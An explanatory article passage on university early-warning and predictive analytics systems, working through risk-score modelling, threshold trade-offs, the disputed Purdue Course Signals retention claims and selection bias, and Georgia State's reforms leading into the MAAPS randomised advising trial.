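# University early-warning systems and what they show about using predictive AI on people

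## How a university early-warning system works

A university early-warning system is software that uses student records to flag students who are likely to fail a course or leave, so that someone can intervene. The design is old for educational software. *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems*, a post on the education-technology blog e-Literate, traces it to Course Signals, a Purdue University project whose basic analytics most later products copied.

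Universities mostly buy these systems to raise retention or persistence. Retention is the share of entering students still enrolled at the same university after a given time, usually a year. Persistence is the share who have graduated or are still enrolled, there or elsewhere. A student who transfers lowers the first university's retention but doesn't affect persistence. The software often doesn't distinguish transferring from dropping out. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (Glandorf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defined a dropout as anyone without a degree who had taken no course at the university for four consecutive terms, which groups students who transferred with those who quit college.

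### From records to a risk score

Ruth, an invented student, is in the first term of a political science degree at a large public university. She lives with her parents, works evenings, and by week five has handed in one essay out of three. Before she arrived, the university had a file on her school grades, test scores, home address and financial need. The course platform, the website where lecturers post readings and collect work, has been adding to it since. According to e-Literate, the four most useful signals at Purdue were logins, assignments handed in, grades and posts in class discussions. Each was measured against the class average, because lecturers use the platform differently and some courses have no online discussion. The weight of a signal also depended on the student's background. A week without logins raised the estimated risk less for an honours student living on campus than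 for a commuter on academic probation.

Other systems use more kinds of data. Gándara and Anahideh (2025) mention swipes of student ID cards in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, and Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction* adds financial records and advisers' notes. Vendors rarely publish full descriptions of their models, but a public-records request revealed some details about those of EAB, a large American vendor. According to *Selling Student Success* (Vasquez, Gándara and colleagues, 2025), EAB's models differed from university to university and often included age, gender, race and veteran status.

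None of this predicts anything until somebody works out how such records went with leaving in the past. The developer takes students whose outcome is already known and fits a statistical model to them. Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education*, did this for Virginia's community colleges. Their model of course completion used 287 predictors. They fitted it to 4.4 million course enrolments from 2014 to 2018 and then tested it on about 754,000 from 2019 that had played no part in the fitting. (A developer who tests a model on the same students used to fit it will get a flattering answer.)

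Their method was logistic regression, one of the simpler choices. It gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted predictors and turns the sum into a probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

Suppose Ruth's background file gave her a 20 per cent risk of leaving, and the model has a weight of 0.8 for missing essays. Her odds of leaving rise from 0.25 to about 0.56, which gives her a risk score of about 36 per cent.

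More elaborate methods improve predictions surprisingly little. Glandorf and colleagues compared six methods on 33,133 students who entered the University of California, Irvine, between 2011 and 2016. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen leaver has a higher score than a randomly chosen stayer; random guessing gets 0.5. After one year, logistic regression reached 0.82 and the best method 0.83. Timing made a bigger difference, with the best method scoring 0.76 after one term and 0.91 after two years, though by then the prediction comes too late for anyone who left in the first year. Some of that late improvement is probably less impressive than it looks. After two years, the strongest predictor by far was the number of terms a student had enrolled. Students didn't count as dropouts until they had been gone for four terms, so the model was presumably identifying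 a fair number who had already left.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is a poor measure here. About 13 per cent of the Irvine students dropped out, so predicting no dropouts at all would have been right 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 90.2 per cent for the best model.

A model can also rank students well but give them inaccurate risk scores. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the students given a 30 per cent risk of leaving do leave. If half of them leave, an adviser who relies on the score will underestimate their risk.

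### From a flag to a meeting

Ruth's 36 per cent has no consequences until someone at the university or the vendor chooses a threshold above which the system flags a student. Ruth is flagged if the threshold is 30 per cent, but not if it is 40 per cent. A false alarm is a flag on a student who would have succeeded, and a missed case is a student who fails or leaves without being flagged. For a given model, lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, and statistics alone cannot determine where to set it. Bird and colleagues used the average success rate in their training data, which is a reasonable convention but is unrelated to how many students a college has the staff to help.

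The vocabulary is a trap for anyone comparing papers. Glandorf and colleagues treat dropping out as the thing to detect, so a false alarm is a "false positive" for them, while Gándara and Anahideh treat graduating as the positive outcome and call the same error a "false negative". (Both kinds of error also fall unevenly by race.)

Lecturers and staff can also raise flags by hand, without a model. EAB's *Missed Connections* describes the company's products collecting such flags about money, mental health and basic needs as well as coursework.

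After the system raises a flag, a person has to act on it. The most famous case is Georgia State University in Atlanta, which used a system from EAB built on 2.5 million past grades. According to *How One University Used Big Data To Boost Graduation Rates*, a 2016 report by the radio network NPR, the system had more than 700 kinds of red flag, updated daily. One of them fits Ruth. Timothy Renick, the vice president in charge, told NPR that 75 per cent of political science majors with an A or B in their first course in the subject went on to graduate, compared with 25 per cent of those with a C. A flag at Georgia State carried no penalty. An adviser, who guides students on courses and degree plans, saw it and contacted the student.

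Elsewhere the software may send the message itself, as at Purdue, where students got increasingly insistent emails urging them to visit the tutoring centre. Blackboard, a maker of course platforms, showed the risk to instructors in its first product and let them decide how to respond. An instructor may see that a student is at risk but not why, because the reason may depend partly on records the instructor has no right to see, such as those about a disability. e-Literate compares this unexplained risk rating to a credit score.

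Ruth's adviser writes to her. She may never open the message, or may open it and not come in. If she comes, the adviser might find that her work shifts clash with a seminar, which the click logs didn't include, and they can look for another section or a summer class. Or the adviser might have nothing to offer. Glandorf and colleagues point out that most of what predicts dropout is hard or impossible to change directly.

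### Why universities buy them, and how many have

Vasquez and colleagues read 161 public documents from 15 vendors in late 2024 and found that the companies mainly presented student success as a matter of university finances. The word "revenue" or "ROI" (return on investment) appeared on all but four of the vendors' websites. Civitas Learning, for example, advertised $1.2 million in net tuition at the University of Central Oklahoma. One vendor pointed out in a blog post that many American states now tie funding to outcomes, and that keeping a student costs less than recruiting one. Rankings give universities another reason to retain students, since the best-known American ranking, from U.S. News & World Report, counts graduation and first-year retention.

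Universities also have a better motive, which is to narrow the wide gaps in graduation rates by income and race. Georgia State, where 60 per cent of students were nonwhite, reported that its low-income, first-generation and minority students had closed the gap, and that its graduation rate had risen six points since 2013. But the university also hired 42 advisers and cut the caseload from 700 students per adviser to 300, and Renick attributed more than 90 per cent of the project's cost to staffing. The figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the advisers.

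The newest adoption figures come from Flaherty and Custer's *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (2026). Of the 130 American technology chiefs who replied in March and April, 72 per cent said their institution used early-alert systems and 54 per cent said it used predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early, so at least 18 per cent of these institutions used alerts without such predictions. Only 17 per cent reported no predictive analytics for student success. The response rate was 6 per cent, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a different sample gives a similar picture. RNL, a company that sells such products, polled 144 institutions in late 2024 for its *2025 Effective Practices for Student Success, Retention, and Completion* (2025). It found early-alert systems at 80 per cent of private four-year colleges, 83 per cent of public ones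 and 88 per cent of two-year colleges. Statistical models predicting which new students would persist were less common, at 59, 58 and 50 per cent respectively.

EAB looks like the biggest seller. ListEdTech's *Retention Systems Used in Higher Education* put EAB's market share at 40 per cent in February 2021, after EAB bought a rival product, Starfish. EAB says its main platform, Navigate360, serves more than 850 institutions and 10 million students. In 2026 it also still listed Starfish, along with the modelling tool Rapid Insight. Other companies selling predictions in late 2024 included Civitas Learning, HelioCampus, Othot and ZogoTech.

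The reorganisation that came with the software at Georgia State has spread much less than the software itself. Renick now helps other colleges reorganise in the same way. In the National Institute for Student Success' *Sustaining Change Insights Report* (2025), he guessed that probably fewer than 5 per cent of American colleges had made similar structural changes to advising, registration and financial aid.

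### A thousand students

A university might have 1,000 new students, 200 of whom will leave if nobody intervenes. This is fairly realistic, since Colleges4Us (2025) lists national persistence as 77.6 per cent for students who entered in 2023. The system flags 200 students, and 100 of them are among those who will leave without intervention.

| | Will leave | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 100 | 100 | 200 |
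| No flag | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model has found half of all leavers, and a student with a flag is two and a half times as likely to leave as the average student. (Its plain accuracy is 80 per cent, exactly what the university would get by flagging nobody.) Now advisers get in touch. They reach half of the flagged students, so 50 leavers and 50 false alarms, and for one in ten of the leavers they reach, the help changes the outcome. The number of students kept is

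$$200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 5$$

Retention rises from 80 per cent to 80.5. The university would have trouble noticing the change, because chance alone typically moves the retention rate of a class this size by more than a point from year to year.

Because the steps multiply, a better model can raise the number of students kept only so far. A perfect one that flagged all 200 leavers and nobody else would keep ten students, if reach and help stayed the same. The university could also keep ten with the mediocre model by reaching every flagged student, or by making the help work for one in five of the leavers it reaches. Lowering the threshold can even reduce the number kept. Suppose the system flags 400 students and catches 150 leavers, but the advisers still only have time for 100 people, chosen at random from the list. They reach about 38 leavers and keep about four.

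### Five claims behind "it works"

When a vendor or dean says an early-warning system works, they may mean that its scores are accurate, that staff use them, that the university reaches students, that the help is effective, or that nobody is harmed. Each claim needs its own evidence, and accurate scores don't prove the others.

Answers about whether staff use the scores vary with who is asked. In Flaherty and Custer's survey, 69 per cent of technology chiefs agreed that their institution used data effectively to support student success. In Flaherty's *2025 Survey of College and University Student Success Administrators* (2025), only 35 per cent of respondents rated their institution highly effective at using such data to drive decisions. The two questions were worded differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Tyton Partners (2025), a consultancy, found that just 3 per cent of frontline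 staff used the AI features in their advising software, often because they distrusted them or had no training.

Almost every institution offers academic advising, but Tyton Partners reported that under half of students knew about it and 29 per cent used it. Institutions may also be using the wrong channel to contact students. In Flaherty's survey, 47 per cent of administrators picked text messages as one of the best ways to get important information to students, and 15 per cent picked email. Students in a companion survey put email first, at 80 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for texts.

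Vendors' own material is thinnest on the help itself. Vasquez and colleagues found companies explaining at length how to detect, say, a student who rarely logs in, but leaving unclear what the college should do next. Civitas Learning's *Student Success Impact Report 2025* (2025) found that only 40 to 60 per cent of initiatives had a statistically significant effect on key outcomes. Civitas sells a product to colleges worried about this, and its figure covers student-success initiatives in general. Still, a vendor seems unlikely to invent so low a number, and it suggests that the one in ten in the example above could be too high for some kinds of help and too low for others.

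People most often skip the question of whether contacting students does harm. The 50 students the advisers contacted because of false alarms were going to stay anyway. If the message persuades one in ten of them that they don't belong at university and they leave, those five departures cancel the whole gain. There is at least a hint of this in a note from AAC&U (2024), an American association of colleges, which reports a Civitas finding that persistence was 8.2 percentage points lower for students who received early alerts. But staff send alerts to students who are already in trouble, so unless Civitas compared them with students in equal trouble who got none, some or all of that difference may have nothing to do with the alerts.

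## Course Signals at Purdue: comparing students who used it with students who did not

Civitas's 8.2-point gap may come from selection bias, a difference in results caused by who ends up in each group and not by the treatment. At Purdue University in Indiana, the same kind of bias worked in the opposite direction and made an early-warning system look remarkably good. Purdue's figures were influential at the time. Doug Clow, a researcher at the Open University in Britain, wrote during the later dispute that he wasn't sure he knew of any project in the field with better evidence. A reader of e-Literate replied that this would be startling if true, given what had just come out.

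### The lights and the messages

Course Signals gave each student a red, yellow or green light for a course. Red meant a high likelihood of failing, yellow a potential problem and green a high likelihood of success, according to a 2010 Purdue University press release, *Purdue-developed student intervention tech available nationally*. The first light could come in the second week of term, while many Purdue students got no grade until week six, seven or eight, Higher Ed Dive reported.

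Students saw the light whenever they opened the course's home page (Campus Technology, 2011). Instructors could send a message with the light by email, text or automated voicemail. Matthew Pistilli, a Purdue research scientist who helped develop the system, said in an NPR story carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2014) that the messages gave "tips, tricks, hints" and were meant not to sound like a forecast of failure.

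Instructors decided whether their courses used Signals and how often to send messages. So a "Signals student" in Purdue's figures is anyone who took a course that used it, even if they got only green lights or never read a message.

Purdue tested the system on nearly 2,000 students between 2006 and 2008, then agreed to turn it into a product with SunGard Higher Education, a software company that later became part of Ellucian (Schaffhauser, 2009, *Purdue and SunGard Higher Ed To Launch Course Dashboard App*). National sales began in 2010. Early publicity overstated the evidence. Schaffhauser relayed a "double-blind" finding that 67 per cent of students with a yellow or red warning improved their effort and grade, as did 78 per cent of those with only a red light. In a double-blind study, neither the subjects nor the people treating them know who got the treatment, but students would probably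 notice a red light. The figures also lack a comparison group, and some students who start a term badly will improve without a warning.

### The 2007 entrants

Pistilli and two Purdue colleagues published the evidence on retention in a 2012 article for EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff. They grouped the 6,652 students who entered in autumn 2007 by how many Signals courses they had taken, then counted how many were still enrolled in each later year. The average scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, come from slides by Campbell and Arnold in *Course Signals*.

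| Signals courses taken | Students | Retention after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | Graduated within 4 years | Average SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 83.44% | 73.14% | 70.47% | 69.40% | 41.20% | 1155 |
| One | 1,311 | 96.57% | 94.13% | 89.70% | 86.50% | about 46% | 1133 |
| Two or more | 207 | 97.58% | 98.55% | 96.62% | 93.24% | 38.65% | 1102 |

(Purdue gave a graduation rate of 45.27 per cent for everyone with at least one Signals course. The 46 per cent for exactly one follows from that by subtraction.)

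Pistilli and his colleagues concluded that Signals "positively affects student retention", and their figures appear to support this. After four years, 87 per cent of students who had taken at least one Signals course were still at Purdue or had presumably graduated, compared with 69 per cent of those who had taken none. SAT scores also seem to help Purdue's case. The students with the most exposure to Signals arrived with the lowest scores, so the university can't simply have given the software to its best students.

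In Purdue's table, retention among students who took at least two Signals courses rises between the first year and the second. Of 207 students, 202 were enrolled after one year and 204 after two, so at least two must have left and come back. The rise is harmless in itself, but it raises the question of how Purdue formed the groups. The EDUCAUSE article describes students who met Signals "at least once in their academic career", so Purdue apparently counted courses over the whole period and sorted the students afterwards. A student who left, returned and only then took a second Signals course would be counted in the top group from the start.

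The group with the highest retention, students who took two or more Signals courses, also had the lowest four-year graduation rate. The EDUCAUSE article gave three reasons. Signals ran mostly in large introductory courses, which better-prepared students often skip because they arrive with credit for them, so the students who had to take two or more needed longer to finish a degree. Purdue students also often change majors, and some majors are designed to take five years. The article predicted that the group would overtake the others by year five. These explanations may be right, but the first implies that students with two Signals courses differed from students with none in ways unrelated to Signals, and a comparison of raw retention rates does not account for that.

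### How 207 students became a 21 per cent gain

On 25 September 2013, Purdue University's newsletter, *Purdue Today*, ran the headline "Purdue software boosts graduation rate 21 percent". The item reported a 21.48 per cent increase in the six-year graduation rate of students who entered in 2007.

The 21 per cent figure compared students who had taken at least two Signals courses with students who had taken none. The newsletter left this out, so a reader could easily have thought that Purdue's overall graduation rate had risen by a fifth. If the group with at least two Signals courses was still about the size it had been two years earlier, 21 per cent of it is at most 44 students. That is 0.7 of a percentage point in an entering cohort of 6,652, assuming Signals was responsible for all of them.

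In the press release, Pistilli called two Signals courses "the magic number" and suggested that students who hear the same advice about study habits from two different instructors are more likely to act on it. He added that a single Signals course was beneficial too.

### More terms, more Signals courses

Mike Caulfield, who worked on online and blended teaching at Washington State University's Vancouver campus, had another explanation for the "magic number" of two courses. His doubts began in August 2012 with the post *Course Signals and Analytics*, where he puzzled over the results for students who entered in 2009. Those who took at least one Signals course were 1.3 percentage points more likely to return for a second year than those who took none, but those who took exactly one were a point less likely. If Signals helps, one course should help at least a little. In an update to the post,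 he asked whether a student who dropped out after one term or one who stayed for two was more likely to have taken two Signals courses.

When the 21 per cent claim came out, he worked the point through on his blog, Hapgood. The steps are these:

1. Only some courses use Signals, so each course a student takes is a fresh chance of meeting it.
2. A student who leaves after the first term has taken about four courses. One who stays for the year has taken about ten.
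3. The student who stays has therefore had two and a half times as many chances.
4. So the group with two or more Signals courses will fill up with students who stayed, even if the software does nothing for anyone.

Caulfield, in *A Simple, Less Mathematical Way to Understand the Course Signals Issue*, likened the Course Signals comparison to one about car accidents. People who have had many car accidents live longer on average than people who have had few, because every extra year of life is another chance to have one, not because accidents lengthen life.

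Course load is a second, smaller reason that taking more Signals courses goes with higher retention. Students who take few courses at a time are more likely to leave, and they also tend to take fewer Signals courses, since three courses a term adds up to six in a year and five adds up to ten. This is true even among students who all finish the year.

One of the numbers in the Hapgood post is wrong. Caulfield supposed that 25 per cent of courses used Signals and said that a student who left after four courses would have about a 16 per cent chance of having taken two of them. If a share $p$ of courses use Signals, the chances for a student who takes $n$ courses are

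$$P(0) = (1-p)^n, \qquad P(1) = np(1-p)^{n-1}, \qquad P(2+) = 1 - P(0) - P(1)$$

With $n = 4$ and $p = 0.25$, the chances are 32 per cent for none, 42 per cent for exactly one and 26 per cent for two or more. The post correctly gives 42 per cent for exactly one and 74 per cent for one or fewer, but its 16 per cent for two or more should be 26. The error doesn't hurt the argument, because a student with ten courses has a 76 per cent chance of two or more, nearly three times as high.

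### A college where Signals does nothing

A hypothetical example shows how large the bias can get. Of 1,000 new students, 200 leave after one term, having taken four courses, and 800 stay for the year and take ten. Signals has no effect on any of them. Courses use it at random, and only the adoption rate, the share of courses that use it, varies.

| Signals courses taken | Leave (5% adoption) | Stay | Retention | Leave (25% adoption) | Stay | Retention |
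|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 163 | 479 | 75% | 63 | 45 | 42% |
| One | 34 | 252 | 88% | 84 | 150 | 64% |
| Two or more | 3 | 69 | 96% | 52 | 605 | 92% |

For students who encounter it twice, a product that has no effect appears to raise retention by 21 points at 5 per cent adoption and by 50 points at 25 per cent adoption. The resemblance between the 21-point figure and Purdue's 21 per cent is a coincidence.

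How well does this match Purdue? For the 2007 cohort, very well, once the inputs are closer to Purdue's. Purdue's table implies that 13.5 per cent of these students were gone after a year, where the example has 20. The adoption rate must have been low, since 77 per cent of the students never met Signals. With 13.5 per cent leaving and 3 per cent adoption, the no-effect model gives groups of 76, 21 and 3 per cent of the cohort, and Purdue's were 77, 20 and 3. The one-year retention rates come out like this:

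| Signals courses taken | No-effect model | Purdue, 2007 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 83% |
| One | 93% | 97% |
| Two or more | 98% | 98% |

The 3 per cent was chosen to match the groups' sizes, not their retention, so the fit in the first and last rows is fairly striking. The middle row is off by about three and a half points, which is too much to be chance in a group of 1,311. Part of the reason may be that Purdue counted courses over a student's whole time there. A student whose only Signals course came in the second year cannot have left in the first. A real benefit from Signals would also raise the figure, and nobody outside Purdue can separate the two effects.

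The model matches Purdue's figures so closely partly by luck. It assumes that every first-year leaver goes after one term, but many finish the year and leave in the summer, having taken as many courses as everyone else. If half of the leavers do that, the same model gives 85, 90 and 92 per cent, and a good part of Purdue's advantage remains unexplained. The argument therefore depends partly on how many of the 2007 leavers left at midyear, which Purdue could have looked up.

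A defender of Purdue might also point to the students who were still enrolled after the first year. Roughly 83 per cent of those with no Signals courses had graduated or were still enrolled after four years, compared with 90 per cent of those with one and 96 per cent of those with two or more. This gap is about half as wide as the one for the whole cohort. But students kept taking Signals courses in their second and third years, so this comparison has the same problem as the earlier one: students who stayed longer had more chances to take them.

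The simple model fits the 2009 cohort much less well. Signals had spread by then, and students with exactly one Signals course no longer had a retention advantage. Caulfield took this as a successful prediction. He argued that as adoption grows, it becomes normal for students who drop out early to have had one Signals course, so having had one no longer distinguishes the students who stay.

This is only partly right. Average retention in the model stays at 80 per cent, and as Signals spreads, retention among students with one Signals course does go from above average to below it, from 88 per cent to 64. But these students always do better than students with none. Their odds of staying are two and a half times as high at any adoption rate, because in the model students who stay take ten courses and students who leave take four. The model also has retention among students without Signals falling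 from 75 to 42 per cent as the software spreads, but at Purdue, two-year retention for students without a Signals course rose from 73 per cent in the 2007 cohort to 82 per cent in the 2009 one.

The model seems to ignore the fact that courses don't adopt Signals at random. Purdue's explanation for the low graduation rate suggests how to repair the model. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 students arrive with credit for the big introductory courses and never meet Signals, and that 190 of them stay. The other 800 take courses as before at 25 per cent adoption, and 190 of them leave. Signals still has no effect. Retention is now 76 per cent for students with no Signals courses, 59 per cent for those with one, 90 per cent for those with two or more, and 82 per cent for everyone with at least one. In 2012 Caulfield noticed this strange pattern, in which students with exactly one Signals course do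 worse than those with none, yet students with at least one do better. The 200 strong students are invented and the gaps are far larger than Purdue's, so this isn't a reconstruction of what happened. But it shows that the dip at one course is no evidence for a magic number.

### Essa's chocolates

In October 2013 Alfred Essa, who ran research and analytics at the publisher McGraw-Hill Education, turned Caulfield's back-of-the-envelope argument into a simulation. According to e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless*, he replaced "took a class using Course Signals" with "were given a chocolate", and Purdue's results still appeared. Students who had received at least one chocolate had higher retention than those who had received none, because students who stay longer have more opportunities to receive one.

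Essa had helped design a competing early-warning system at Desire2Learn, a maker of course platforms. He didn't think the result doomed such products. He told Straumsheim (2013), in *Student retention software comes under microscope*, that the products were meant to make sure students did well in a course, and that it was "a huge leap" from there to promising better retention.

A simulation of this kind can show that the bias is enough to produce a pattern like Purdue's, but not that Signals had no effect, because the bias could be masking a modest real benefit. Caulfield never claimed that Signals had no effect. In 2012 he wrote that if he had to bet, he would bet on Signals having some positive impact, and in *Purdue Course Signals Data Issue Explainer* (2013) he still expected one, though well below 21 per cent. He objected that a buyer choosing between Signals, coaching and more student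 aid needs to know how big the effect is. Some years later, e-Literate described the question of longer-term effects as open, with no proof either way.

### Purdue's answer

Pistilli responded for Purdue in an interview with Straumsheim. He described the work as "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates" and nothing more, and said that more research was needed. Essa had urged Purdue to give other researchers as much of the data as possible. Pistilli replied that he was open to discussing it but that open access could violate students' privacy.

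Michael Feldstein, who writes e-Literate, thought that privacy was a poor reason here, and he seems to be right. He pointed out in e-Literate's *Purdue's Non-Answer on Course Signals* that nobody needed the detailed records Signals collected of what students did online to check the retention claim. A table without names would do, with one row per student per term showing how many courses the student took, how many used Signals and whether the student enrolled again. Purdue could even have kept the data to itself and rerun its own analysis as Caulfield had suggested, leaving out students who dropped out in the first term and comparing only those with a full load of courses.

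A month after the story broke, the university had made no official response. Feldstein argued in e-Literate's *Purdue University Has an Ethics Problem* that it owed one, partly because it was making money from a licence that rested on the disputed claims. The researchers were staff without tenure, working with data that Purdue controlled, and probably couldn't have answered without its permission. A comment on e-Literate, apparently from Kimberly Arnold, one of the original researchers, is consistent with this. The writer had moved to the University of Wisconsin, could not comment directly on recent developments at Purdue, and called many of the critiques necessary.

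John Whitmer, another researcher in the field, thought the criticism of Purdue was too harsh. He commented on Caulfield's explainer that the university hadn't sought publicity. As he recalled it, NBC had run a segment on Signals, dozens of calls had followed, and Purdue had handed the implementation to a commercial firm. He cited the Purdue research himself because he couldn't find any other empirical study of how this type of early-alert system affected retention. Caulfield replied that selling something on the strength of research brings extra obligations. His previous employer had been thinking of buying Signals, largely because the research seemed strong, and that was why he had looked into the figures.

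Outsiders should also have caught the problem. Clow, who had a paper in the same proceedings, said Arnold and Pistilli's paper had almost certainly been peer reviewed for a 2012 conference on learning analytics. Others in the field had then cited it for more than a year.

The claim continued to circulate after it was criticised. In July 2014 Signals was the main example in an NPR story on learning analytics, and Feldstein (2014), in *NPR and Missed (Course) Signals*, objected that some of the research claims the story repeated were "likely false". The following year Steve Tally, a communications and marketing specialist at Purdue, told Higher Ed Dive that "raw data" showed graduation rates 20 per cent higher for students with at least two Signals courses. He said two courses worked so much better than one because Purdue was "changing students' academic behaviors". The article includes a caveat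 that the data are in dispute, but this is missing from the passage as Feldstein quoted it the day it appeared, so the editors may have added it later.

e-Literate's *68 Percent of Statistics Are Meaningless, Purdue University Edition* is Feldstein's response, and by then he had lost patience. He said that Purdue's leaders had known about the controversy and decided not to answer, that none of the researchers on the project still worked there, and that the university should issue a retraction and an apology. The original mistake was almost certainly an honest one, in his view. It is harder to say that about the repetition.

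### The course grades

Purdue also had results on grades within the courses that used Signals. Caulfield's objection doesn't apply to them because they don't depend on how long students stayed. In 2013 both Caulfield and Feldstein wrote that the grade findings were unaffected.

The EDUCAUSE article compared three courses with an earlier run of the same course, under the same professor and in the same season of the year:

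| Course | Group | Students | A or B | C | D or F | Withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agronomy | Signals | 78 | 80.8% | 14.1% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| | Earlier | 78 | 69.9% | 23.3% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Statistics | Signals | 297 | 56.9% | 27.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| | Earlier | 486 | 30.5% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 5.1% |
| Psychology | Signals | 2,263 | 65.2% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| | Earlier | 2,445 | 56.3% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.8% |

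The agronomy rows contain a couple of small errors. The Signals percentages add up to 101, and the percentages for the earlier students can't come from 78 students, though they fit 73 exactly. If there were 73, the number of students with Ds and Fs fell from three to two, and the rise in As and Bs could well be chance. The other two courses are large enough to rule chance out. In psychology, about one more student in eleven earned an A or B, and in statistics it was more than one in four.

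Apart from chance, the difference could also be due to the two groups taking the course at different times. Caulfield raised this in 2012, before he turned to the retention claim. Retention among students who never used Signals had risen nine points in two years, so something else was improving at Purdue, and a later class might well do better than an earlier one with or without the software. *Purdue achieves record student success* (2014), the university's own publicity, reports that entering students had improved in test scores and preparedness for the eighth year in a row. A Signals class was therefore likely to be somewhat stronger than the one before it.

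Having better students can hardly explain the 26-point difference in statistics. But the same professor may have written an easier exam, or rebuilt the course while adopting the new software. The professor also knew which class had Signals and presumably gave the grades. The most enthusiastic instructors may also differ from the rest. In the courses that Purdue counted as successful, instructors sent between 4.8 and 6.2 rounds of messages on average, compared with 2.3 overall, and an instructor who writes to students six times in a term probably helps them in other ways too.

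In psychology, a little of the improvement also seems to come from students withdrawing instead of getting a D or F. Ds and Fs fell by nearly six points, while withdrawals rose by just over one. An early red light may persuade a student to drop a course before failing it, which is often sensible but doesn't mean the student learned more.

There is some evidence that Signals raised grades, though it is weaker than the word "unaffected" suggests. As part of this evidence, the EDUCAUSE article reports that students in Signals courses sought help earlier and more often than their peers, for example at the biology resource centre. This fits the theory behind the system, which was that struggling students don't know when to ask for help.

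Even if Signals did raise grades, that wouldn't necessarily have improved retention, for two reasons Caulfield gave. First, students have limited time, so a course that keeps sending them reminders may take hours they would have spent on another course. His daughter's maths teacher was so strict about homework that she put off studying for everything else. Second, many students leave because of money or trouble at home. Their low grades are a symptom of those problems, so raising the grades won't keep them enrolled.

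### What became of Signals

By 2013, other companies had built on Purdue's design, and both Blackboard and Desire2Learn sold products with many of the same features. But according to e-Literate's later history of such systems, no commercial developer that Feldstein knew of copied the emphasis on writing to students and teaching them to look for help, which was the part Purdue had a theory about.

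It is unclear when Purdue stopped using Signals. The system took its data from Blackboard, and Purdue University's *Deadlines and helpful information as Purdue system moves to Brightspace* gives 24 August 2020 as the date Blackboard access ended for main-campus courses, so the original version can't have run there much longer. Neither Purdue nor anyone else seems to have published a reanalysis that accounts for how long students stayed, and the data needed for one have never become public. Purdue later joined ten other universities in a randomised trial, but it tested the work of advisers, not the traffic lights.

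## Randomised trials of advising guided by alerts and scores

Supporters of early-warning systems most often cite the success of Georgia State University. Its six-year graduation rate rose from 32 per cent in 2003 to 54 per cent in 2014, according to *Building a Pathway to Student Success at Georgia State University*, a case study by the non-profit research organisation Ithaka S+R. The share of students with Pell grants, which are federal grants for low-income students, went from 31 to 58 per cent, and average SAT scores had been falling, so the university didn't achieve this by admitting richer or better-prepared students. Mark Becker, the president at the time, called predictive analytics a major factor in the improvement, Higher Ed Dive reported.

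But the alerts only began in 2012, nine years into the rise, and Georgia State had been changing other things since 1999:

| Started | Reform | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | First-year students take their classes together in groups of 25 | 95% of first-years in 2013–14 |
| 2005 | Student tutors in courses that many fail | 9,700 students in 2013–14 |
| 2006 | Introductory maths moves largely to computer labs | 7,500 students in 2013–14 |
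| 2008 | $1,000 scholarships for students who narrowly lose a state one | 377 students since 2009 |
| 2011 | Small grants to clear unpaid fees | 4,200 students since 2011 |
| 2012 | Alerts, 42 new advisers and a central advising office | 43,000 meetings in 2013–14 |
| 2012 | Summer classes for the tenth of new students most at risk | 320 students in 2014 |

Some of these measures must have mattered a good deal. The share of students who dropped, failed or withdrew from introductory maths fell from 43 to 19 per cent, or about 1,800 fewer such outcomes a year across 7,500 places. Ithaka S+R concluded that no single measure accounted for the rise.

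Data did play a part, though often not by flagging individual students. For example, staff noticed that only 29 per cent of students who declared a nursing major graduated. The official minimum grades for the major were lower than the grades students needed to get in, so some spent years retaking courses in the hope of a place. The university raised the minimum and limited retakes.

Ithaka S+R wrote that the 42 advisers hired in 2012 more than doubled the staff and cut the load from 1,500 students per adviser to 300. Doubling the staff would only halve the load, so NPR's starting figure of 700 is probably closer.

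More recent publicity tends to count degrees, which is worse evidence than a graduation rate because the count also rises when a university enrols more students. Georgia CEO's *Georgia State University Reports Record Growth in Bachelor’s Degree Completion* (2025) reports a record 5,652 bachelor's degrees in 2024–25, a third more than in 2010–11. Renick's *Demystifying Evidence-Based Student Success Research* (2023) gives 7,758 degrees for 2019–20, up 84 per cent "since launch of new advising model". The two figures can't both count only bachelor's degrees. The larger one probably includes two-year degrees from a college that Georgia State absorbed in 2016.

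The next slide but one in Renick's talk asks "How do we show causation?", and the answer is a randomised trial.

### What MAAPS tested

A randomised trial assigns people to treatment or control at random, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start. That removes the problem with the Purdue figures, because a student can't get into the treatment group by staying longer. Georgia State led a trial called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS) with an $8.9 million federal grant. Ten other large public universities took part, and Ithaka S+R evaluated the trial.

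In the summer of 2016 the universities listed 20,018 new students who came from low-income families or were the first generation in their family to go to college. Ithaka S+R drew 10,946 of them and assigned half to a treatment group and half to a control group by lottery, about four weeks before term. It then removed 97 who did not qualify and 360 who never enrolled, which left 10,489. On the third day of term these students received an email about the study that didn't tell them which group they were in, and on the fourth day the advisers began writing to the treatment group.

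Another 452 students opted out or died, 294 in the treatment group and 158 in the control group, leaving 10,037 in the final analysis. Presumably a student who keeps hearing from an extra adviser is more likely to opt out. The imbalance is within the limits that American education researchers accept and is too small to change the overall result much.

If Ruth had been in the treatment group, she would have had a MAAPS adviser, and at most universities she would have kept her usual adviser too. Most MAAPS advisers started with 150 students or fewer, far below the normal load. Her MAAPS adviser would have planned her courses for each term until graduation, watched for alerts about her grades and registration, and contacted her when something went wrong. The alerts could come from a predictive system, from instructors or from the adviser's own checks of a dashboard. Control students received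 their university's ordinary advising.

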